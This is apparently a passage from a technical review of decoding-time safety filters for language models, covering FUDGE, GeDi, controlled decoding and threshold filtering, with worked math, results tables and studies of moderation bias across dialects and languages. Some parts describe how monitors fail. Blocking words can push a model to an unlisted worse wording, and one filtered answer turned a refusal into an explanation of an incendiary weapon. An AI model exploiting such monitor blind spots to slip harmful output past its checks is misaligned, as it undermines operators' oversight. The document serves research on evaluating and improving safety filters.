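### Banned words and ideas that survive

A more recent study, *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model can still convey an idea after a filter has removed the words for it. Two open models played Taboo in Italian, using 194 cards from the board game. In Taboo, a player describes a target word without using certain closely related words, and others try to guess it.

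The researchers either told the model which words to avoid or blocked those words, and others with the same root, during generation. One version of the block applied token redrawing to whole words. It let the model write freely until it completed a forbidden word, then returned to the first token of that word, ruled that token out and continued.

People guessed the target from 38.1% of the descriptions written under a block and 23.4% of those written under instructions alone. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking leads the model to paraphrase precisely, while instructions make its descriptions cautious and vague. The percentages match 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, so the difference is a little under two standard errors. Only eight people guessed, and the models always generated the most probable token.

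The block also led one of the models to use the target word more often, especially with its reasoning switched off. Using that word loses the game at once, but the filter didn't stop it because the word was not on the blocked list. Similarly, a safety filter that rejects some wordings may raise the probability of a worse one that the monitor doesn't recognize.

### Which acceptable text disappears

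False alarms also change what a model writes, and they affect some kinds of acceptable text more than others. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags a share f₁ of one kind of safe text and f₂ of another. Conditioning multiplies the ratio of the first kind to the second by (1 − f₁)/(1 − f₂), so the balance stays the same only if the two false-alarm rates are equal.

Even simple rules can block harmless words. One Taboo card listed the Italian exclamation "per la miseria" as forbidden. A version of the filter that blocked word roots in advance then treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden too. It masked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles.

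*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) examined methods that retrain a model on nontoxic text or apply a classifier during generation. These methods made models worse at continuing text in African American English and less likely to use that dialect or mention minority groups. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also found that a classifier's biases carried over to the language model. A filter that redraws tokens could plausibly do the same, by replacing a flagged dialect word with a more standard one while the answer otherwise continues normally.

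Some toxicity classifiers still wrongly flag African American English more often than standard American English. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested one model and found this gap at every threshold except the extremes, so moving the threshold between those extremes would not remove it.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety systems for image generators with harmless prompts in several English dialects. PromptGuard intervened on 20.2% of prompts in standard American English, 43.6% in African American English and 49.8% in Chicano English. Typing errors of a similar extent did not explain the difference. Suppose a language model wrote 10% of its safe answers in African American English and the rest in standard American English. If a filter rejected them at PromptGuard's rates for those dialects, the African American English share would fall to 7.3%. But SLD, another system tested, intervened on fewer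 than 1% of harmless prompts in every dialect, so a large difference between dialects is not inevitable.

A text's topic can affect moderation as much as its dialect. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too much content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. They also missed hate speech that used no obviously hateful words. A monitor with both faults would remove acceptable discussion of prejudice from P* while leaving in some prejudiced text.

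*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) complicates the comparison between groups. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. The excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8, among sentences that differed only in the group they named. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups.

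Much of the raw gap therefore came from the choice of test sentences. That matters less for the distribution of filtered text than for deciding whether a classifier treats identical sentences differently. If people in one group use reclaimed words more often, a monitor that flags those words removes more of their acceptable speech, even if it treats identical sentences the same for every group.

### Differences between languages

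Both error rates can also vary by language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies quoting a hateful remark, and hateful sentences without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table gives their results for two safety models in three of the languages. The last column, m/(1 − f), is the factor by which conditioning would multiply the odds of a hateful sentence if a model's output contained both kinds.

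| Monitor and language | Harmless flagged | Hateful missed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.96 |
| PolyGuard, English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.02 |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.51 |
| PolyGuard, Hindi in Latin script | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.92 |

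In Hindi written in Latin script, the Qwen monitor flagged 20% of the harmless sentences and 23% of the hateful ones. Filtering with it would discard a fifth of the harmless sentences and barely change the proportion of hateful sentences among the rest. Individual native speakers averaged 92% accuracy across the two kinds of sentence, so people could usually tell them apart.

These sentences were designed to be hard, so the rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary text. The two monitors were also tested outside their usual setting, since they are built to classify chatbot conversations and Sabadin and colleagues presented each sentence as a user's request. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems. On chatbot responses, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports a far smaller difference between languages for the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model,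 with an F1 of 77.5 in Arabic and 78.9 in English.

Tests in other languages suggest that the problem extends beyond hate speech. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that specialized safety models were worse than general-purpose language models at judging safety in African languages, because they flagged harmless text in some cases and missed harmful text in others.

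## Classifiers that predict whether the finished text will pass

Exact lookahead needs a monitor simple enough to write as an automaton or a list of token weights. For any other monitor, a developer can train a neural network to estimate the pass probability h directly from the prefix. *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) describes the standard method. A discriminator is a classifier that predicts whether a text has some property.

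### Learning h from finished texts

The classifier's training data comes from finished texts, each labelled as passing or failing. Every prefix of a text becomes a training example with the label of the whole text, so a 100-token answer that passes supplies 100 examples labelled "passes". During generation, the system multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's output for the prefix plus that token, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

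Such labels would give a monitor false alarms on harmless openings, but they are the right ones for estimating h. If 1,000 training texts begin with "Sure" and 100 of them pass, the classifier sees the same prefix with both labels, and its best prediction is 0.1. Write r for the label (1 or 0) and h for its average at a given prefix. The expected squared error of a prediction v is then

E[(v − r)²] = (v − h)² + h(1 − h).

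The last term doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest at v = h. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for neural networks. If the base model wrote the training texts and some regularity conditions hold, training on the noisy labels converges to a stationary point of the error measured against the true h.

If the classifier's output equals h at every prefix, FUDGE applies the exact per-token rule and samples from P*. This requires training labels that record whether the monitor flagged anything during generation, because labels based only on the finished text would train the classifier to predict the pass probability under a more lenient monitor.

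A classifier of this kind can steer toward a goal several words away. Yang and Klein had a model complete a couplet whose second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, the model wrote "pretty clear" rather than just "clear", so the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable.

### What makes the classifier differ from h

h belongs to a particular base model. A classifier trained on other text learns how often that text passes, which may be very different after the same opening. Yang and Klein sampled ten million texts from their base model for two of their tasks, but for a third, translation into more formal English, they trained the classifier on a separate collection of formal and informal sentences. Changing the temperature or replacing the model also changes h. Mudgal and colleagues found that their prefix scorer still worked on a base model it had not been trained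 for. That shows an inexact estimate can raise the score, but not that the outputs follow the new model's conditioned distribution.

Balancing the training data causes a less obvious error. Developers often resample so that half the examples pass and half fail, and Yang and Klein, who did not do this, thought it would probably have improved their results. But if a share G of the base model's outputs pass, a classifier trained on balanced data learns the odds

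h/(1 − h) × (1 − G)/G

instead of h/(1 − h). Suppose G is 0.9. A prefix with an h of 0.99 then gets a prediction of 0.92, and one with an h of 0.5 gets 0.10. The better prefix is twice as likely to pass, but the classifier makes it look nine times as likely. A developer who knows G can remove the extra factor.

FUDGE also scores only the 200 most probable next tokens, because the classifier has to run separately on each one. This usually makes little difference, but it can exclude most of the tokens the exact rule would pick when the likely tokens rarely lead to text that passes. Suppose the top 200 tokens hold 99.9% of the probability and each has an h of 0.0001, while every other token is certain to pass. The exact rule would pick one of the other tokens 91% of the time, but FUDGE can't pick them because it doesn't score them.

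Rescaling cancels any error factor shared by all the candidate tokens, so only relative errors among them matter, and ordinary training does not target relative errors. Predicting 0.01 when the true probability of passing, h, is 0.0001 gives about the same squared error as predicting 0.89 when h is 0.9. But the first mistake makes a token a hundred times too likely relative to its competitors, while the second changes the balance by about 1%. Weng and colleagues instead fit their token weights to the logarithm of the score, which penalizes mistakes at low probabilities much more heavily.

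Operators who multiply the outputs of several classifiers also assume that the outcomes are independent given the prefix. Yang and Klein did this for the couplets, with classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. Suppose a safety system has one classifier for violence and another for personal data, and 10% of the continuations of some prefix contain both while the rest contain neither. If both classifiers are accurate, each outputs 0.9 and the product is 0.81, but the true h is 0.9.

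### GeDi: a language model as the classifier

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They trained a small language model on labelled text, with a code at the start of each text that gave its class. The system runs this model twice at every position, once with the code for the desired class and once with the code for the undesired one. Let A and B be the probabilities of the prefix plus a candidate token under the two codes, and let π be the assumed share of texts in the desired class. Bayes' rule gives

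P(desired | prefix + token) = πA / [πA + (1 − π)B].

Each run gives the probabilities of all next tokens, so two runs are enough for a vocabulary of any size. Krause and colleagues estimate that for a typical vocabulary of more than 20,000 tokens, two runs take about 10,000 times less computation than running a classifier on every candidate.

The formula uses only the prefix, but it predicts whether the finished text will pass, because A is the total probability of all desired texts that begin with that prefix. If the two class models perfectly described the base model's passing and failing outputs, and π equaled G, the formula would give h. For detoxification, however, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on an even split of toxic and non-toxic comments that the base model had not written. They also changed the formula in two ways.

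One change adjusts for length by raising A and B to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and α is a scale learned in training. They report that this works better for texts of varying length. It also weakens the evidence from any single word as the text grows. Suppose one word is 1,000 times as likely in toxic text as in non-toxic text, every other word is neutral, and α is 10. After 10 tokens the odds in favour of "toxic" are 1,000 to 1, but after 100 tokens they are 2 to 1.

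The other change raises the class probability to a power ω before multiplying it by the base model's probability. Bayes' rule corresponds to ω = 1, and Krause and colleagues used ω = 30. Suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability, and the probability h that the text will pass is 0.9 after one and 0.8 after the other. The last column assumes ten choices in a row with the same ratio between the two values of h.

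| Exponent ω | Safer token chosen | Safer token chosen ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact rule) | 52.9% | 0.17% |
| 2 | 55.9% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 64.3% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 97.2% | 75% |

If the classifier is exact, every output already passes the monitor at ω = 1, so a larger exponent can't make the outputs safer by that standard. It only shifts probability from passing texts with slightly riskier openings to passing texts with slightly safer ones. A larger exponent can compensate for a weak classifier, but it makes the text much less varied.

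The detoxification guide sometimes cut texts off mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues explain that it cannot classify a text as non-toxic with confidence until the text has finished, so it probably led the model to end texts early, before they could become toxic. They fixed this by raising the prior probability of "non-toxic". The exponent probably contributed to the early endings. If a text has a 95% chance of passing when it continues and is certain to pass when it stops, the exact rule multiplies the odds of stopping by 1.05, while an exponent of 30 multiplies them by 4.7.

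### Harmful now, or harmful when finished

Putting an existing monitor's score into the FUDGE formula avoids training a new classifier, but whether this works depends mostly on what the score measures. The formula uses the probability that the finished text will pass, while many monitors estimate whether the text so far is harmful.

In the address example, the word "Sure" discloses nothing. A monitor that scores only the text so far gives it a perfect score, so multiplying by that score leaves the word's probability at 0.5, as token redrawing does. But h, the chance that a text starting with "Sure" will pass once finished, is 0.1, and the word's probability in P* is 0.091. A better monitor of the same kind would not help, because the score for "Sure" is already correct.

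Multiplying by the present text's score can also suppress an answer that P* keeps. Suppose only the monitor's verdict on the finished text counts. The answer that quotes the claim about bleach and then rebuts it scores badly just after the quotation, even though it may be very likely to pass once finished.

The present score also stops affecting the choice of token once the text contains something harmful. If every candidate for the next token scores 0.05 because of an earlier sentence, the scores cancel when the system rescales the probabilities. The model then samples from its unfiltered distribution, even if one candidate would lead to a correction and another to further instructions. An estimate of h would still differ between those two candidates.

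According to Yang and Klein, the key difference between FUDGE and earlier methods of its type is that FUDGE considers the text still to come. In their topic experiment, they compared it with a simple baseline that made words from a list more likely at the next position, without looking further ahead. The baseline often just repeated the listed words, and human raters gave its fluency 2.50 out of 5, against 4.21 for FUDGE. The baseline also had no classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead.

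Predicting whether a text will pass is harder than judging it once it is finished. Weng and colleagues point out that a classifier predicting the outcome from a prefix has to implicitly account for how the model is likely to continue. Einbinder and colleagues make this easier by giving their classifier the base model's hidden states, which presumably contain information about what the model is about to write, and by training it on whether the finished answer was safe.

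An operator can find out which kind of score a monitor produces by collecting prefixes that score about 0.9, having the base model finish each one several times, and counting how many outputs pass. If the score is a good estimate of h, about 90% will pass. A monitor that scores only the text so far will do badly on prefixes like "Sure".

### Tilting by an expected score

Sometimes the aim is a high score and not a yes-or-no verdict. Let r(x) be the score of a finished output. A common objective for a distribution Q is

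J(Q) = E_Q[r(x)] − β × KL(Q‖P),

the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences, uses an objective of this form. Its solution is

P_β(x) = P(x) × exp(r(x)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take the log of this equation to get r(x) = β log(P_β(x)/P(x)) + β log Z, and substitute it into J:

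J(Q) = β log Z − β × KL(Q‖P_β).

Only the last term depends on Q, and it is zero exactly when Q is P_β. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to approach this distribution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies how to sample from P_β without retraining the base model.

If passing outputs score 1 and failing outputs 0, P_β multiplies the weight of every passing output by exp(1/β), so their relative probabilities don't change. As β approaches zero, the probability of failing outputs goes to zero and P_β converges to the conditioned model, P*.

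Sampling from P_β one token at a time requires a function W in place of h. W(prefix) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations of that prefix. Multiplying each token's base-model probability by W(prefix + token)/W(prefix) gives P_β exactly, because the W terms cancel from one token to the next, as the h terms do.

Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, averages r before exponentiating. It trains a network to predict V, the average of r over the continuations of a prefix, and multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV). They prove that this rule is optimal for an objective that trades off score against KL divergence at each token separately, and they note that this objective is more restrictive than the one for whole texts. With λ = 1/β, the rule matches the one that uses W if r is already certain for each candidate token. Otherwise log W is larger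 than λV, and the gap is wider for prefixes whose outcome is more uncertain, so controlled decoding penalizes uncertain prefixes too heavily.

When r is 1 for passing outputs and 0 for the rest, V equals h. The table shows both rules applied to the address example, using the correct values of h, which are 1 after "Sorry" and 0.1 after "Sure".

| λ | "Sure", exact P_β | "Sure", exp(λV) | Address given, exact P_β | Address given, exp(λV) |
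|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 28.9% | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 1.1% | 0.55% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.01% | 0.004% | under 0.001% |

At λ = 1 the two rules give "Sure" nearly the same probability. As λ grows, that probability approaches 9.1% under the exact target, which is its value in P*, but approaches zero under controlled decoding. At the same λ, controlled decoding gives the address less often, which an operator may want, but it also nearly eliminates the harmless question that can follow "Sure". The classifier is perfect here, so more training data would not remove the difference. FUDGE, with the same h, would sample from P*.

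Mudgal and colleagues mention the option of using the logarithm of a safety probability as the score, which creates a similar problem. FUDGE averages the pass probability over continuations and then takes the logarithm, whereas controlled decoding would average the logarithms. If failing outputs have a safety probability of zero, their score is minus infinity, and so is the average for any prefix that has any chance of failing. The method would then rule out nearly every prefix.

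Other methods change the formula further. According to Einbinder and colleagues, ARGS adds a multiple of the score to each candidate's probability and picks the candidate with the highest total, so it doesn't sample. They also note that Cascade Reward Sampling, which keeps or rejects chunks of text, uses an outside safety score in place of V. Unless that score predicts whether the finished text will pass, the method has the same problem as filters that judge only the text so far.

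### The original tests

Yang and Klein's strictest test of FUDGE was on poetry, and they did not test it on safety. They gave GPT-2 Medium the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to write a second line that had the right metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence, and a program checked all three. With FUDGE it succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a version of the model retrained for the task and 0% for the unmodified model. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time because the program rejects loose rhymes and old pronunciations. More than half of FUDGE's lines failed, so multiplying by a learned probability does not enforce a rule.

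In the topic task, each method generated 420 short texts about subjects such as space or politics. Raters comparing pairs of texts judged 74% of FUDGE's to be on topic, against 45% for PPLM, an earlier method that adjusts the model's internal activations. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate all 420, and PPLM took a few hours. In translation from Spanish, FUDGE raised the average formality score of an off-the-shelf model's translations from 0.45 to 0.51 and brought them slightly closer to the human references.

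Krause and colleagues tested detoxification by using a guide with 345 million parameters to steer GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. The prompts were openings of toxic comments, excluding openings that were already plainly toxic. People rated 100 samples from each system on toxicity (1 to 3) and linguistic quality (1 to 4).

| System | Toxicity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 1.45 | 3.23 |
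| With a guide trained partly as a classifier | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| With a guide trained only to generate text | 1.13 | 3.25 |

In a separate timing test, the guide raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds, while PPLM took 3.1 seconds. In all the experiments, the next token was the most probable one after reweighting, with a penalty for repetition. The results therefore show how far GeDi can steer a model, but not what distribution it would produce if tokens were sampled.

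### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later papers use both methods as baselines, mostly on GPT-2. Weng et al. and Yidou-Weng et al. list results for 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead to toxic text. GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of each prompt, and Perspective, an automatic scoring service, rated their toxicity from 0 to 1. The middle columns give each prompt's highest toxicity score, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5. DExperts reweights tokens using one small model trained for the desired style and another trained for the undesired one. DPO retrains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers.

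| Method | Average worst score | Any toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| FUDGE | 0.302 | 37.1% | 13.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 |
| Token weights with lookahead | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 |

In Yidou-Weng and colleagues' full table, the share of prompts with any toxic continuation falls from 0.254 to 0.015, though they describe this as a fall in average toxicity.

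Both learned classifiers do badly here. GeDi barely reduces toxicity and more than doubles perplexity. FUDGE lowers the average worst toxicity score but raises the share of prompts that produce something toxic, and Weng and colleagues take its very low perplexity as a sign of unnatural repetition. They argue that a crude classifier with exact lookahead can beat a sophisticated one that only estimates how the text will continue. Tests with required keywords also favor exact lookahead, which included all the given words in every sentence, while FUDGE did so in only 47%.

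The toxicity results are weaker evidence for this argument than the size of the gap suggests. Most of the baseline figures come from earlier papers. The lookahead method's token weights were trained on scores from Perspective, the service also used to evaluate the results, while the original GeDi guide was trained on a separate set of labelled comments. The last row of the table also includes a sharpening step that, much like GeDi's exponent, exaggerates differences between predicted probabilities. Without that step, 2.6% of prompts led to toxic output, the same as with DPO.

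Weng and colleagues offer indirect evidence about fidelity to P*. The entropy of the continuations, which measures their variety, was 52.1 for GPT-2 Large, 52.5 with lookahead and 39.5 after DPO. A model conditioned on avoiding rare outputs should be about as varied as the original, so DPO probably moved much further from P* than lookahead did.

Reusing old scores is risky because Perspective changes over time. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) therefore reran all the methods they compared and scored the new outputs. The table above mixes older and newer scores, so small gaps between its rows mean little.

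Einbinder and colleagues made the most direct comparison for newer models, testing controlled decoding, ARGS and Cascade Reward Sampling on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a small Gemma 4 model. Every method used the same estimate of h, so differences in the results come from the formulas, not the classifiers. They also tested their own method, which rejects tokens whose estimated h is below a threshold. The table is from a test that compared only controlled decoding and the threshold method, and it shows the percentage of answers that an AI judge rated harmless on three sets of prompts.

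| Prompts | Base model | Controlled decoding | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 79.5 | 93.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 88.5 | 92.5 |

The standard errors are two to three points, so only the first of the gains from controlled decoding is clearly larger than chance. But the test used λ = 0.2. At that value, the method favours a token certain to lead to a safe answer over one certain to lead to an unsafe answer by a factor of only 1.22. The test shows that a weak tilt has little effect, which the formula already implies.

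A wider comparison varied λ from 0.2 to 10 and also changed the other methods' settings. The threshold method stayed closest to the base model's answers at a given level of safety, with similar or slightly better helpfulness. The three older methods altered answers more often, and on safe outputs they lost some helpfulness and some safety. Einbinder and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the meaning of each answer with that of the base model's answer to the same prompt. This captures how much a method changes individual answers. Two independent samples from the base model can differ in meaning, so a perfect sampler of P* might not score well.

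## Threshold filters and errors that grow with length

The threshold method in that comparison, which Einbinder and colleagues call value-filtered decoding, needs less information from its classifier than the exact per-token rule does. The exact rule depends on the ratios between the values of h for different tokens, while the threshold method depends only on whether each token's h is above or below a chosen number c.

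### How the filter works

At each position, the system draws up to K candidates and keeps the first whose estimated probability of leading to a safe answer is at least c. If none reaches c, it keeps the candidate with the highest estimate. "Safe" means that a judge model would label the finished answer safe, so the classifier estimates h for a monitor that reads only finished answers.

Apart from the fallback, this is token redrawing with a monitor that looks ahead. If the values of h were exact, the filter could run out of acceptable tokens only at the start. The h of a prefix is the average h of its possible next tokens, so if a prefix has an h of at least c, at least one of its next tokens does too.

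### What the threshold guarantees

Einbinder and colleagues prove that a filter using exact values never makes a prompt's answers less safe on average. If a prefix has an h of at least c, removing next tokens with an h below c can only raise the average h of those that remain. The proof repeats this step backward from the end of the text.

With exact values of h, any threshold c above zero would block every unsafe ending, because a finished answer has an h of either 0 or 1. With a tiny c, the filter would become the mask that removes only true dead ends. Higher thresholds are useful because real classifiers can't reliably recognize the token that makes an answer unsafe, and because turning away earlier avoids awkward endings like "mortg".

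The second guarantee limits how many safe answers the filter disturbs. It disturbs a safe answer if the base model would have written that answer and the filter rejects one of its tokens. The share of safe answers disturbed is at most

c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p,

where p is the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely, and the average is over safe answers. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, the limit is 4.8% at c = 0.3, 11% at c = 0.5 and 44% at c = 0.8. Once c reaches p, the limit is 100% and no longer restricts anything.

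The average simplifies to (1 − s)/s, where s is the share of all answers that are safe, so an operator can compute it without knowing p for each prompt. But the limit for a single prompt depends on that prompt's p. At c = 0.5, the filter may disturb every safe answer to a prompt that the base model answers safely less than half the time.

The proof follows the odds against safety, (1 − h)/h, as a safe answer grows. Dividing these odds by their starting value, (1 − p)/p, gives the prefix's probability among the prompt's unsafe answers divided by its probability among the safe ones. This ratio starts at 1. Its average over the next token of safe answers equals its current value, because the probabilities among safe answers cancel. A quantity with this property, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1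 has at most a 1/L chance of ever reaching L. An h below c corresponds to a ratio above (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), and the reciprocal of that level is the limit for the prompt.

The address example shows how tight the limit can be. In it, h is 1 for "Sorry" and 0.1 for "Sure", and p is 0.55.

| Rule | "Sorry" answer | "Sure" answer | Safe answers disturbed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 4.3% |
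| Threshold 0.11 | 1.000 | 0 | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| Threshold 0.50 | 1.000 | 0 | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| P* | 0.909 | 0.091 | – | – |

No threshold produces P*, even though the values of h are exact and every delivered answer is safe. Below 0.1, the filter keeps both openings without changing their relative probability. Above 0.1, it removes "Sure" along with the harmless question that could follow it. The filter ignores differences in h above the threshold. At c = 0.5, for example, it doesn't favor a token that is certain to lead to a safe answer over one that does so half the time, while the exact rule would double the first token's probability relative to the second.

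### Leaving safe answers alone

Einbinder and colleagues don't aim for P*. They reason that any change to the base model's answer may damage qualities the safety score doesn't measure, such as helpfulness, style and coherence, so changing an answer that was already safe risks this damage for no benefit.

A system can meet this aim without matching P*, because the aim concerns individual answers and P* concerns their proportions. In the two-letter example, redrawing never changes a text that passes the filter, but it makes AB twice as common as BA. The aim allows this because it covers only safe answers and does not determine what should replace unsafe ones.

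Restarting until a finished answer passes achieves both aims, because it delivers every passing draft unchanged and samples exactly from P*. The two aims conflict only when a system intervenes before the answer is finished.

### Results with a trained classifier

A trained classifier only estimates h, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. Einbinder and colleagues therefore choose c from data. They let the base model answer held-out prompts, keep the safe answers and record the lowest estimate of h in each. Then they set c to the highest value that leaves at most a share α of these minimums below it, with a small correction. If new prompts resemble the held-out ones, the filter disturbs at most α of the safe answers on average. This holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad one requires c to be so low that the filter prevents few unsafe answers.

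The main experiments used Mistral-7B as the base model and set K to 40. The classifier's training data came from 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 sampled answers to each. In the earlier comparison with controlled decoding, the filter needed an α of 45% to reach its score on HH-RLHF. The table shows the results at other settings.

| Limit α | HH-RLHF harmless | HH-RLHF unchanged | BeaverTails harmless | BeaverTails unchanged |
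|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 48.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 31.0% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 15.0% |

The harmlessness scores have standard errors of one to three points. At the 5% setting, the filter changed 16.8% of the HH-RLHF answers. Safe answers can account for only about 4 points of that, so the filter must have changed most of the 16% that were unsafe. If every unsafe answer it changed had become safe, the harmless share would have risen to about 96%, but it didn't rise. Many of the replacements were probably unsafe too, as expected when redrawing keeps the opening of an answer. BeaverTails shows the same pattern.

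The instructions for a released version of the classifier, HenDav's *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, are consistent with this. They advise against steering with the threshold that limits false interventions, because it triggers few interventions and barely changes the unsafe rate.

The filter can also make a safe answer unsafe, as it did in three of the six examples that Einbinder and colleagues print. In one, the base model declined to explain an incendiary weapon and suggested reading about its history. The filtered answer described its information as educational and then began to explain the weapon. The researchers selected these examples, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

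At the 45% setting, the filter changed 56% of the HH-RLHF answers, about two thirds of which would have been safe anyway, and 6.5% of the results were still harmful. Restarting whenever the judge rejected a finished answer would have changed only the 16% that were unsafe and left none that the judge considered harmful. But the filter works during generation, so the system doesn't have to hold back the answer or write it again. Generation slowed from 69 tokens per second at the 5% setting to 45 at the 85% setting. At 85%, the filter also used the fallback in about 70% of HH-RLHF answers, compared with under 10% at all other settings and on the other datasets.

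All of these scores depend on one judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both labelled the classifier's training data and graded the filtered answers. If the judge consistently misses some kind of harm, the classifier learns to miss it too, and the final score doesn't reveal the problem. The researchers agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 answers (91.4%) after revising its instructions to improve agreement. Those instructions count any explicit slur as unsafe, even in an answer that explains why the word is offensive, so "harmless" here means acceptable under a strict standard.

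### How the filter handles errors

The classifier ranked safe and unsafe answers well, but its probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, perhaps partly because its training gave unsafe examples more than twice the weight of safe ones. That weighting alone would lower the best-fitting score for a prefix with an h of 0.9 to 0.79. A distortion of this kind preserves the ranking, so it has no effect on a threshold filter once the operator has calibrated c. It would affect the exact rule, which uses the values themselves.

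An error also has no effect on the filter unless it moves a token across the threshold. Under exponential tilting, the rule behind controlled decoding, every error affects the distribution. If the estimates are wrong by up to 0.1, the tilted distribution at one position can shift by up to 1% in total variation at λ = 0.2 and by up to 46% at λ = 10. With the same errors, the filtered distribution doesn't shift at all if no token's h is within 0.1 of c, but it may shift a great deal if many tokens have h in that range.

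Einbinder and colleagues also simulated errors with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and compared the average true h of the tokens each rule chose. With two clusters of tokens, a threshold of 0.55 and random errors of up to 0.2, the filter's average was 0.25 higher than tilting's. When the errors pushed each value toward the wrong side of the threshold, the difference was 0.19. Little of this difference reflects robustness to errors. The filter's average would have been much higher even without errors, because the researchers set the tilt so that the estimated h averaged exactly c, while the filter required every token to reach c.

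Longer answers give the filter more chances to make a mistake. With exact values, the limit on disturbed answers is the same at any length. But if random errors push an acceptable token below c once in every 1,000 tokens, the filter will disturb 39% of safe 500-token answers. An operator who calibrates c on short answers therefore can't assume that the same α will hold for long ones.

### Small errors that add up

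With the exact per-token rule, tiny errors can accumulate even if the system never rejects a good token outright. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a model that writes A, B or C with equal probability at each position. A text passes if it contains no C, so A and B always have the same h, and P* gives them equal probability. Suppose the estimate of h is correct except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is A.

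With an ε of 0.1, the system writes A 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This bias is hard to notice at a single position but becomes easier to detect in longer texts. Over H letters, the expected excess of As grows in proportion to H, while the random variation in the number of As grows only with √H. The total variation distance from P* therefore grows roughly like ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1.

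| Letters | Total variation from P* |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Every output still passes the filter, so counting failures would not reveal the bias. In a real system, the classifier might slightly overrate a certain phrase or tone, and that phrase or tone would then become far too common in long answers.

A threshold filter could avoid this bias or make it much worse. If the threshold were below every non-zero h, the filter would reject only C and sample P* exactly. But a prefix without a C has an h of two thirds raised to the number of letters left, which is tiny at the start of a 100-letter text. At c = 0.5, every candidate would fail for the first 98 letters. The fallback would choose the candidate with the highest estimate each time, so the text would begin with 98 As.

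### Why consistent estimates escape

An estimate is consistent if its value at every prefix equals the average of its values after the next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The true h is consistent, but the biased estimate above is not. After a B, its average over the next letter is 5% higher than its value for the prefix, so the system has to rescale the probabilities to correct for the difference. These rescalings build up over the text.

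With a consistent estimate v, no rescaling is necessary, and the intermediate values cancel over a whole answer, as they do under the exact rule. The probability of producing answer x is P(x) × v(x)/v(start), so errors in the middle of the text have no separate effect. If v is within 10% of the truth for every finished answer, the total variation distance from P* is at most 4.8% at any length. If a consistent v is exactly right for finished answers, it must equal h everywhere, as working backward from those answers shows.

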